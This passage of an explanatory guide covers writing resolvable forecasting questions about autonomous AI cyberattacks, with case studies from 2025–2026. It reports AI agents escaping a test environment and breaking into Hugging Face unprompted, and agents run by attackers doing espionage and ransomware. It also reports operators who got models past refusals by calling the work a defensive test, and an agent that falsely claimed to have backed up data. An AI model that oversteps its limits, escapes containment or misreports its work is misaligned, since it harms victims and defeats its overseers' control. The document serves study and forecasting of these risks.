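# Writing resolvable forecasting questions about autonomous AI cyber incidents

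## What a forecasting question is and what makes it resolvable

A forecasting question is a question about the future that comes with written rules for deciding the answer. While it is open, people and, increasingly, computer programs give probabilities on it. Later a resolver, which may be a person, panel, vote or program, applies the rules and declares the answer, and the forecasters get their scores. Forecasters have long used this format for elections, epidemics and rocket launches, and since at least 2023 they have also used it for cyberattacks in which an artificial intelligence (AI) does some or all of the work. In recent cases the AI is usually an agent, which is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal.

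Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, considers a question resolvable when its readers would agree on the answer and would have agreed beforehand on what counts. This standard is hard to meet for attacks by AI agents because attackers rarely explain themselves, victims see only the traces on their own machines, and the fullest account often comes from the company that sells the AI model.

Several platforms host such questions, and they differ mainly in what forecasters stake. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities without trading, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On Manifold, users buy and sell shares in an answer with play money, and the price serves as the probability. Polymarket works in much the same way, but with real money in the form of cryptocurrency. Kalshi is also a real-money market, but it trades in dollars and a US federal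 regulator oversees it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a project of the American research organisation RAND, collected probabilities from a crowd without trading. It has since closed, and its archive is read-only.

### The parts of a question

One question in that archive, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), has all the usual parts. The rest of its title specifies the victim, critical national infrastructure in a G20 country, and the deadline, 1 July 2026. Many forecasters will read little beyond the title, so Metaculus tells writers to make sure it doesn't give a false impression of how the question might resolve.

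The background comes next and helps people start forecasting. RAND's background cited a survey in which half the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, and a case that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier. Background should not determine how the question resolves. On Metaculus, the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

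Under the resolution criteria, the question would resolve Yes only if a single attack met three conditions before the deadline: the attackers made substantial use of AI; a government, a major security firm or a similar body linked them to a state; and the attack measurably disrupted infrastructure, for instance through an outage of two hours or losses above $1 million. The criteria also specify the resolution sources: major news organisations, government agencies, cybersecurity firms and official statements. The threshold for the AI condition was low, since credible reporting only had to describe the attack as "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or something close.

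Metaculus suggests using the fine print for details that would clutter the main text. RAND's question had no separate fine-print section, but it listed the 19 countries that counted and excluded criminals without state ties, spying that left operations untouched, and shutdowns that defenders ordered purely as a precaution. Such details can determine the answer. An attack on the Polish grid would not have counted, however many homes lost power, because Poland is not among the 19. Details can also conflict with each other. The list of qualifying disruptions included "data theft affecting operations or services", so a hospital that took its booking system offline after a theft might have qualified, or might have fallen under the exclusion for defensive shutdowns.

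A question also needs dates. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* distinguishes three: the opening date, after which writers should not change the text; the closing date, when forecasting stops; and the resolution date, when the answer should be known. Closing and resolution can fall on the same day or weeks apart. RAND's question opened on 19 December 2025, then closed and resolved on 1 July 2026. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened on 9 December 2024, closed a day later and resolved on 1 January 2025. The deadline in a question's title is separate from all three dates. Manifold's version of the Metaculus question has a deadline of 2033, and a puzzled user asked why the market was set to close in 2030.

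### What happens to the forecasts

Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts on the RAND question. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the question resolved No. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes as the mean squared error of the forecasts, so that lower is better. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

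where p is the probability of Yes and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The crowd's last forecast therefore scores (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016, close to perfect. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Had the resolver declared Yes, the same 4% would have scored (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216, nearly the worst possible. If one headline with the words "AI-assisted" in it was enough to tip the decision, that is how much could hang on the headline.

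The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 4% and reports q has an expected score of 0.04(1 − q)² + 0.96q², which is smallest at q = 0.04. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Metaculus uses a different proper rule, based on logarithms, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Its *Scores FAQ* illustrates that moving from 99% to 99.9% barely improves a forecaster's score if they are right and makes it much worse if they are wrong.

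Annulment means cancelling a question because nobody can apply its criteria fairly. Forecasters then receive no score, however good their work was, and traders on a market may get their money back. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts stay unclear, for example because reports conflict, and "annuls" it when the facts are clear but the question is not. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, points out that people who expect a question to end without an answer have less reason to work on it.

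One Metaculus case is directly relevant to cyber questions. Users forecast whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question was about the first occurrence, but the writer did not know that Facebook had already introduced such a feature before the question opened. The question resolved as ambiguous, and no forecasts were scored.

### The clairvoyance test

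Metaculus recommends a test that it credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say for certain whether its criteria were met. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has difficulty passing. It is hard to define a goal in an AI and to tell one kind of goal from another.

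An incident from July 2026 shows why more facts would not help. OpenAI had given AI agents a test to solve in a closed environment. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the agents got online, concluded that the company Hugging Face would have the solution, and broke into its systems. Nobody had told them to do that, but they were still trying to solve the test people had given them. Whether the break-in was a new goal or only a means to the old one depends on what "goal" means, so even a clairvoyant who had read every line of the logs could not settle the question.

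Metaculus advises replacing such a question with several specific, testable ones. Instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?", it suggests asking about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's share of reserves and the public debt. A cyber equivalent that a clairvoyant could answer might be whether an AI developer will publish, by a set date, a report that one of its agents entered an outside organisation's system during a test without being instructed to.

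Passing the test is not enough, because a resolver, unlike a clairvoyant, sees only what somebody publishes. Gil recounts a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm it. The department declined to comment, so the market resolved No. The wording was clear, but traders had been thinking about whether North Korea would launch a missile, and the outcome also depended on whether the department would confirm it.

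### Six ways a question fails

The AI Forecasting Dictionary, an online guide for people who write questions about AI, describes six failure modes in *Best practices for question writing*. One is *ambiguity*, the use of terms that can mean many things. The title of Metaculus' question *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role...* (2025) has two such terms, "large-scale" and "important", which both leave room for argument.

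*Underspecification* is a different problem, in which the rules don't cover a case that could well come up. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) specified the harm (a death, $10 million of damage, or a large organisation unable to function) but not how much the language model had to do. On Manifold's copy, a user asked whether mass phishing would count, with a model writing more fraudulent emails than a small team could. The question resolved No, but its criteria don't settle whether mass phishing would have counted.

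A *spurious resolution* fits a question's wording but not what the question was meant to measure. The Dictionary's example is a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat, which would have produced a Yes on a question about deadly incidents in the contested South China Sea. The RAND question had a similar problem because AI-written phishing was enough to meet its AI condition. It could have resolved Yes if state hackers had used a chatbot to polish one email, done everything else by hand, and closed a port for an afternoon. That result would have been useless to anyone who wanted to know about autonomous attacks.

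A question has a *trivial pathway* when its answer depends on something other than what the writer cares about. For example, the number of AI-run intrusions Anthropic will report next year depends largely on whether it keeps publishing reports.

*Failed parameter tuning* means choosing a number that leaves little uncertainty about the answer. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked forecasters about a disaster that would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it 1%, and it resolved No. A 1% forecast for a catastrophe is useful, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the smaller attacks that were more likely to happen.

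The last of the six is the *non-incentive-compatible* question, on which the best-scoring answer differs from the honest one. An example is whether a cyberattack will permanently wipe out the forecasting platform. Forecasters get the best score by answering as close to 0% as the site allows, whatever they believe, because nobody will be scored if the answer is Yes.

When real money is at stake, forecasters may also try to change the outcome. Gil relays a trader's account of a Polymarket market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. According to the trader, someone paid Soulja Boy on a live stream and offered him more if he deleted tweets. A market on the first AI-run attack would create a more harmful incentive, because a trader could profit by launching one. Metaculus generally rejects questions that could give someone a motive to do harm, but makes exceptions where there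 is wide public interest.

Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. Gil notes that when a rule leaves no room for interpretation, a sensible resolver can't correct the result if the literal wording conflicts with the intention, as happened with the missile.

### The stages of an intrusion

Anyone writing about cyberattacks also needs names for their parts, because an AI may do one part and a person the next. An intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission, and it usually happens in stages. The attackers first choose an organisation and map which of its machines they can reach. They then get in with a stolen password or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first machine they enter seldom holds what they want, so they gather passwords there and try them on other machines, moving from one to the next. Finally, they steal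 data, destroy it, or use ransomware to encrypt it and demand payment for the key. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the agent never saved the key, so an attack that looked like extortion in effect destroyed the data.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The breakdown by stage is more useful to a question writer, because the answer to "Did an AI carry out this attack on its own?" depends on the stage. People picked the targets, approved the move to active exploitation and signed off on which data to take. Claude mapped the networks, wrote the exploits and tested the stolen passwords.

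### A year of firsts

In November 2025 Anthropic called this campaign the "first documented case of a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale". In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced a narrower first, an attacker with an exploit, believed to have been developed with AI, for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In July the security firm Sysdig announced the first fully agentic ransomware attack, the one with the lost key. On 16 November, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google said its analysts believed they had found the first attack that AI ran with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. That same month, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure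 Operators* (2026), Switzerland confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded.

Most of these claims can be true together, since each of the words "largely", "ransomware" and "Switzerland" limits the scope of a claim. Sysdig's and Google's November claims are harder to reconcile, because both firms describe an AI running a whole attack. One possible difference is that Google's case included finding the flaw automatically, by comparing software before and after a patch. Some claimed firsts also prove less significant than they first seemed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), researchers at the security firm ESET presented PromptLock in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype from a university lab.

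Suppose someone had opened a question in December 2025 on when the first autonomous AI cyberattack would take place. A resolver could defend July 2026 or November 2026 as the answer. A resolver who accepted Anthropic's case would have to conclude that the attack happened before the question opened, and the forecasters, like the Facebook forecasters, would get no answer and no score.

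## Incidents from 2025 and 2026 to test a definition against

A writer can find weak points in a definition of an autonomous cyberattack by testing it on past attacks. Six that became public between November 2025 and November 2026 are useful for this. In each case, somebody said that an AI had done most or all of the work, but people played a different part each time. For each attack, a resolver would want to know who reported it, who gave the AI its goal, who chose the target, what people did during the operation, what the attackers accessed or damaged, and what somebody claimed it was the first example of.

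### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. The account is a self-report, which is one from an organisation whose own product is involved. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its model write and run programs. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said tried to get into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a "handful" of cases.

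People set the goal of collecting intelligence, chose the targets, and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test. Once an operation was running, their main job was steering, or making decisions that change or approve what the AI does next. They had to approve exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to reach further machines, and the choice of data. In a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

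The split of work between Claude and its human operators depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing and using an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time. Anthropic estimates the human share of total effort at 10 to 20%. Both figures can be right, because the examples leave out choosing the targets and building the system that ran Claude. But Anthropic also describes the AI's 80 to 90% as a share of "tactical" work in the full report and as a share of "the campaign" in the summary. A resolver could not determine from these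 documents whether the AI did at least 85% of the attack.

The attackers took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and in one example Claude created a hidden account for later use. Anthropic reported no outages or destroyed data. It saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams, so some of these intrusions may have continued without Claude.

Anthropic claimed several firsts. The main one was a cyberattack that ran "largely" without human intervention, according to the full report, or "without substantial human intervention", according to the summary. "Largely" fits a long operation in which people made half a dozen short decisions. Whether "without substantial" also fits depends on whether "substantial" refers to how much people did or how much it mattered, because the attack would have stopped without their approvals. Anthropic also made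 the narrower claim that this was the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

Outsiders could check little of this, because Anthropic named no victims and its report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that security firms often publish so that others can look for the same attackers. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it inferred much of the AI's independence from the pace of the requests. The summary originally gave that pace as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script could reach it.

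Anthropic did not claim that the attack was fully autonomous. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A question that asks for an attack "without human intervention" should therefore resolve No on this case, even if the whole report is accurate.

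### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, Clark's team at the cloud security firm Sysdig reported what they considered the first documented ransomware attack by an AI agent, with a language model running the extortion "end-to-end" (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator, the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its task.

The agent entered one server, collected passwords and keys there, and then attacked its real target, a separate production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, removed whole databases and left a ransom note. It is less certain whether the agent also stole the database's contents. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the data to another machine, but Clark found no evidence of this and treats it as the agent's assertion. A resolver who relied on that comment could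 easily resolve a question about data theft incorrectly.

Clark's case that no person was at the keyboard rests largely on how the agent worked. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, explained its reasons in the comments, and went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. But according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark also said that a person "still set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. The agent also had a working administrator password for the database, which Sysdig never saw it steal. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, but Clark's own report lists its origin as unknown. So "end-to-end" covers only what happened after a person chose the victim, and perhaps after a person obtained the password.

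The main objection from outside came from Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence analyst at the security firm Expel, quoted in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. Walton complained that second-hand reports had begun to use JADEPUFFER as a name for the AI and overlooked the human operator. He thought an unskilled person had directed the model, let it encrypt a system without keeping the key, and didn't provide their own Bitcoin address for the ransom.

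Walton's point about the Bitcoin address is less certain than he suggests. The address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Clark could not tell whether the model had made the address up or the operator had supplied it, because he had no access to the agent's instructions. For the same reason, nobody outside the operation knows exactly what goal the operator set.

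Two details affect how to count this case. Clark mentions text that somebody had "planted" on the target for the agent to read, and a file that landed in a "jail", which suggests, though he does not say so outright, that Sysdig was running the first server as a decoy. If so, only the database server belonged to a real victim, and Sysdig knows about the attack on it from commands captured on the first server. Sysdig has also published a second report, in which the same operator returned with ransomware built to destroy trained AI models. In a question that counts incidents, this could be a second attack or part of the first.

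Brandefense (2026), another security company, noted in September that the account still depended on a single vendor and had no official confirmation. If a question required confirmation from a government agency or a second firm, this attack would not yet have resolved it Yes.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Sysdig's report, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that somebody had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first account of the attack, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used and referred to whoever was behind them as the attacker. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

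OpenAI later published a technical report with a much fuller chronology. Agents in a test environment reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. A question with a 15 July deadline would have covered an attack that nobody had yet made public. A resolver working on 18 July would have known about the attack but not who operated the agents.

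OpenAI's staff set the goal. They were running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Two models took part, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, in several separate test runs.

This makes the case very different from JADEPUFFER. On 6 July, Walton warned against the idea that AI attackers were choosing their own targets, since for now "bad actors" still controlled and directed them. Within a week, agents that no bad actor was directing had picked a target and broken into it. Walton was right about the case he was discussing, but a definition based on his description would have excluded this one.

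OpenAI's staff did not steer the intrusion, but they made decisions about the tests in the weeks before it. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's network. Staff traced it to the test, and those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July staff shut down an internal service that agents had taken over. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. If a question excludes attacks that people "approved", someone will argue that letting the tests continue counted as approval, even though staff did not know that an attack on Hugging Face would follow.

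The known damage grew with later disclosures. Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI later reported that agents had also run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also attacked one other outside service. The incident might have fallen short of a harm threshold based on the first disclosure but met it based on OpenAI's report.

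Some earlier events in the same report could change the answer to a question about dates. On 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's access token, which someone had exposed on the internet, to look for a file it needed. On 26 May other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site and put a small program there. OpenAI has found no connection between the 26 May activity and the July intrusion. If using someone else's token counts as entering a system without permission, the first intrusion happened in May and the public learned of it months later. Between 26 June and 4 July the agents controlled one of OpenAI's own services, which matters if a question does not require the victim to be an outsider.

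Hugging Face wrote that the attack was unlike anything it had handled before and matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, but it did not claim a world first. Forecasters who search for the word "first" could miss the incident, even though it has the clearest evidence of the six cases that an AI chose its own victim.

It is also the best-corroborated case, because the victim and the operator both described it and agree on the main facts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the story was told, but it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and worked with two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, which planned to publish their own report. Later coverage is less reliable on the important question of whether the attack was targeted. In November Otto wrote that the hack did not appear to be aimed at specific targets, but according to OpenAI, the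 agents sought out Hugging Face because they thought it had what they needed.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

The source for the next case is also an AI company, but one that was neither the victim nor the provider of the models. On 12 August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on research by Dream, an Israeli AI and cyberdefence company. According to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files during routine monitoring. The files described a four-day operation that used eight openly available AI models. The evidence is unusual because it comes from the attackers' own files, without a provider's logs or a statement from the victim.

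According to TechRadar, the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, then "hit" Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. "Hit" could mean that the agents got in, or only that they tried. The difference would probably decide the answer to a question about critical infrastructure.

The human role is unclear. The operators told the models that the work was a routine test of cyber readiness, much as the attackers Anthropic described had done with Claude. TechRadar reports that the agents then switched methods whenever something blocked them. It does not say whether a person chose each organisation or the agents moved between them on their own, or whether anyone approved steps along the way.

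Collin Hogue-Spears, a director at the software security company Black Duck, accepted in comments to TechRadar that the agents had run the intrusion from end to end, but he questioned how new it was. Every confirmed way in used a familiar weakness, such as passwords built from employee numbers. The system included an AI search for unknown flaws, but Hogue-Spears said it ran on two public sample projects and led to no confirmed exploit against the live systems. A question that required the AI to discover a new flaw and use it on a victim would have resolved No, even though TechRadar had summed the operation up as a "vulnerability hunting attack".

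Hogue-Spears also thought that Dream's evidence about the attackers' origin was thinner than it looked. The operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, and the stolen files were in Traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan. Only the notes are evidence about the attackers, because Taiwanese files would normally be in Traditional Chinese. He concluded that the evidence supports a Taiwanese target and an operator who writes mainland Chinese, and that the choice of targets fits the mainland's interests.

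TechRadar went further and wrote that China had launched the attack. Dream had not tied it to any particular group or confirmed the target, saying only that it had alerted a government in the "Asia-Pacific". Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs declined to comment, and the Chinese authorities did not respond. A resolver who needed government confirmation of the attack, or a named state behind it, would have had neither.

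Sysdig and Hugging Face had both already described earlier attacks as "end to end" when TechRadar ran its "world-first" headline. The "world-first" claim holds only with an added condition, such as that the victim was a government.

### The Spanish data breach

In mid-September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach carried out with an AI agent. This is the first incident in this series with a public authority as its source. The damage was comparatively small. Constantin (2026) reports in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the agent modified personal data and accessed invoices.

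TIC's en la Web's *La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (2026) adds that a third party used an agent built on a well-known language model. The operator was therefore someone outside the company, but their identity and motive remain unknown. The two most detailed summaries also differ on the order of events. TIC's en la Web says the agent searched for flaws in generic files, then logged in and explored the application. Noticia's *В Испании расследуют первую атаку ИИ на персональные данные* says it entered with valid credentials and only then looked for flaws by itself. If a person gave the agent a working password, it did not get in on its own. A question that requires the AI to achieve the initial entry would therefore depend on how the agent got the credentials, which nobody has published.

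The strongest caution came from the AEPD, which, Noticia reports, stressed that the information came from the affected organisation and that the agency had not yet verified it. A question that accepts "a government agency reports an attack by an AI agent" as sufficient might still have resolved Yes that week, even though the agency had only reported receiving a notification and relayed the victim's account.

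Journalists described the breach differently. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, wrote that the agent had "allegedly" chained the steps together and called the case a potential milestone. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, presented it as Spain's first AI-powered data breach. Markovic's (2026) headline, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, can be read as a claim about Spain or about the world. The safest claim is the narrowest one, that this was the first such breach reported to the Spanish regulator, since another Spanish company may have suffered one earlier without recognising or reporting it.

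### Google's exploit_agent

Google published the last of the six on 16 November 2026 in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The report describes a system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent. The system finds a flaw by comparing software before and after a patch, then writes an exploit and runs it automatically.

Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, and did not name a group or a state. One of the Russian-language files has instructions on where the user should enter the keys that give the system access to AI models, so a person evidently had to set up exploit_agent, even if nobody touched it afterwards. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto does not say how many victims there were, what kind of data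 it was, who chose the French sites or when the attacks took place.

Otto's claim of a first is broader than Google's and covers every stage of the intrusion. In the sentence he quotes, Google says only that attackers had, for the first time, used such tools to automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with nobody in the loop, meaning finding a flaw and using it to get in. Searching the network, guessing passwords and keeping access come later. Google found scripts for these jobs, but Otto does not say whether the AI or a person ran them. The word "discovery" could also mislead, because exploit_agent starts from a patch for a flaw that the software's maker already knows about.

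The Jerusalem Post wrote in *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* that until then no known AI model could carry out cyberattacks independently of human input. Hugging Face had reported such an attack four months earlier, so a resolver who relied on a single news story from November would miss the July intrusion.

Neither Otto nor The Jerusalem Post quotes an outside expert who had examined exploit_agent, so the claim to a "first" comes only from Google's analysts. Google also has a commercial interest, since its companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), presents the findings together with its own AI security product. The claim could still be true, but a resolver would have only Google as a source and no named victim.

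The same quarterly report describes other incidents that a question about the frequency of such attacks might count. Google saw attackers use openly available AI hacking tools against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia, with the AI running particular phases of live intrusions. Google also warned that much of what looks like AI hacking fails. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and most were probably written by AI. Anyone counting attacks would have to decide whether to include such attempts.

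### The six cases side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the published accounts leave the point open.

| Case | Reported by | Who set the goal | Who chose the target | What people did during the operation | What the attack accessed or damaged | "First" claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Anthropic, the provider | The operators | The operators | Approved key steps, perhaps 4–6 decisions per campaign | Login details, configurations and sensitive data from a handful of about 30 targets | First large-scale attack largely without human intervention |
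| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | Clark of Sysdig, a security firm | A person; exact instructions not stated | A person | None that Sysdig detected | 1,342 records encrypted, databases deleted; theft unverified | First documented agentic ransomware |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the operator | OpenAI staff | The AI agents | Did not direct the intrusion; had let testing continue after earlier alerts | Credentials, limited internal data, four private code repositories | None for the world; new to Hugging Face |
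| Taiwan, August 2026 | Dream, a security firm, as told by TechRadar | Unnamed operators | Not stated | Not stated | 85 government accounts, over 2,500 personnel records | "World-first" end-to-end attack, in TechRadar's headline |
| Spain, September 2026 | The victim, through the AEPD, as told by Noticia | An unnamed third party | Not stated | Not stated | Personal data changed, invoices accessed | First breach by an AI agent notified to the AEPD |
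| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google, a technology and security company | Unnamed Russian-speaking hackers | Not stated | None, according to Google | Data from French websites; kind and amount not stated | First fully automated discovery and exploitation of flaws |

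## Deciding which event to ask about

"An autonomous AI cyberattack" could mean at least four kinds of event, so a question that uses the phrase leaves the resolver to guess which one the writer meant. In an unattended attack, criminals or a state release an agent against a victim and let it work alone, as the operators of JADEPUFFER and exploit_agent apparently did. In an unintended break-in, an agent given a harmless task or a test enters a real system that nobody told it to enter, such as Hugging Face's. Self-spreading malware uses a model to get from one machine to the next. In a proof of concept, researchers show that an attack works, with no real victim.

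### Four events, four worries

Forecasts of unattended attacks are mainly useful to defenders, who want to know how many more attackers they will face once an attack takes little skill or labour. Unintended break-ins are better evidence of whether AI developers can control their own models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign of lost control, because the model pursued one narrow objective using whatever it could find, including stolen credentials.

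These two worries call for different remedies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* suggests that the most capable models have so far helped cybersecurity overall, probably because their developers restrict who can use them. Those restrictions keep strong models away from criminals, but they didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were running inside OpenAI. Better isolation of the tests might have helped in that case, but it would do nothing about criminals, so a policymaker choosing between the two measures needs two forecasts, one for each worry.

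People worry that nobody will be able to stop self-spreading malware. If the model runs on the infected machines, no provider can shut it off by closing an account. A proof of concept harms nobody, but it can give early warning of what attackers may do next. Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a website that collects such cases, lists an AI-driven worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released on a test network of 33 machines. A question about attacks that counts proofs of concept can resolve Yes without anyone having been attacked.

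Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* mixes two of these worries. It resolves to the year of the first compelling evidence for either of two things, a virus with a neural network that somebody built to do harm, or an AI that escapes by itself to gain computing power or avoid being switched off. The trouble with this is easier to see in a yes-or-no version. If the two events are independent and have probabilities a and b, the probability of at least one is

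1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a forecaster gives a 55% chance to a criminal releasing a virus and an 11% chance to an AI escaping, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is about 60%. Swapping the figures gives the same result, although the first forecast is mostly about criminals and the second mostly about runaway AI. Asking for the date of the first event has a further drawback. The question closes once a criminal's virus appears, so readers learn nothing more from it about escapes.

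A question's title and its criteria can also describe different events. One Manifold question, *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated...*, was about an AI agent also known as OpenClaw. The rest of the title specified that the bot had to do this "to another host" and without its owner's help. This sounds as if the bot had to copy itself to another machine, but the criteria only required it to send data to one without a person's instruction or approval, so uploading a log file might have been enough.

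Splitting the events up is safer. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* lists incident types, each with its own probability. One is a cybersecurity incident directly attributable to an agent's misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Another is a cybersecurity incident caused by an AI system in ordinary commercial use.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

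Metaculus question 16014 asks whether an AI system will be "reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system before 2033". The community forecast rose from 91% to 95% during autumn 2024 and was also 95% in June 2025. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question were a little less sure, at 88% in April 2025. Another Metaculus question had the same title but a deadline of the start of 2025. Its 29 forecasters gave it 5%, and it resolved No.

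The two questions have the same background text, so the twin's criteria are a good guide to what 16014 is meant to measure. A Hugging Face dataset of old forecasting questions preserves those criteria. They required a credible source to report that an AI had entered a non-public system without being given credentials in advance. They excluded cases where someone had trained or directed the AI to enter "the system in question". If the source was unsure whether a person had directed the AI, the resolver had to wait for a source that was confident.

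Under the fine print, an AI pursuing a "nearby goal" counts, such as one that was told to make money appear in a bank account and decided by itself to hack something. An AI that somebody trained "more broadly to gain unauthorized access", for instance to as many companies' accounts as possible, does not count. People can help the AI as long as they don't direct it, so an AI that tricks an employee into giving up a password would still qualify.

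The Hugging Face intrusion fits the first of these cases and, at first sight, the second. The argument for Yes is that the agents broke in only as a means of solving the test. Nobody asked them to do it, "at least not explicitly", according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat*. They also stole credentials along the way rather than receiving them in advance.

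The argument for No is that hacking was the point of the test. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work. A resolver might decide that they had been prepared "more broadly" for unauthorised access.

Yes is the better answer. The fine print excludes broadly trained hackers because the victim was among the systems they were told to attack, but Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test. Forecasters should not have to infer this from the reason for an exclusion. One more sentence about agents assigned to hack inside a test would have settled it.

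Even then, the question could not have resolved Yes until OpenAI's disclosure, because Hugging Face's own announcement was not enough to rule out a person giving directions.

JADEPUFFER would not count, because a person chose the victim, and exploit_agent probably wouldn't either, because somebody built it to break into systems. The 95% on question 16014 was therefore a forecast about unintended break-ins, though a reader who saw only "independently" in the title could easily have thought it was about criminals.

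### Access outside a "designated environment"

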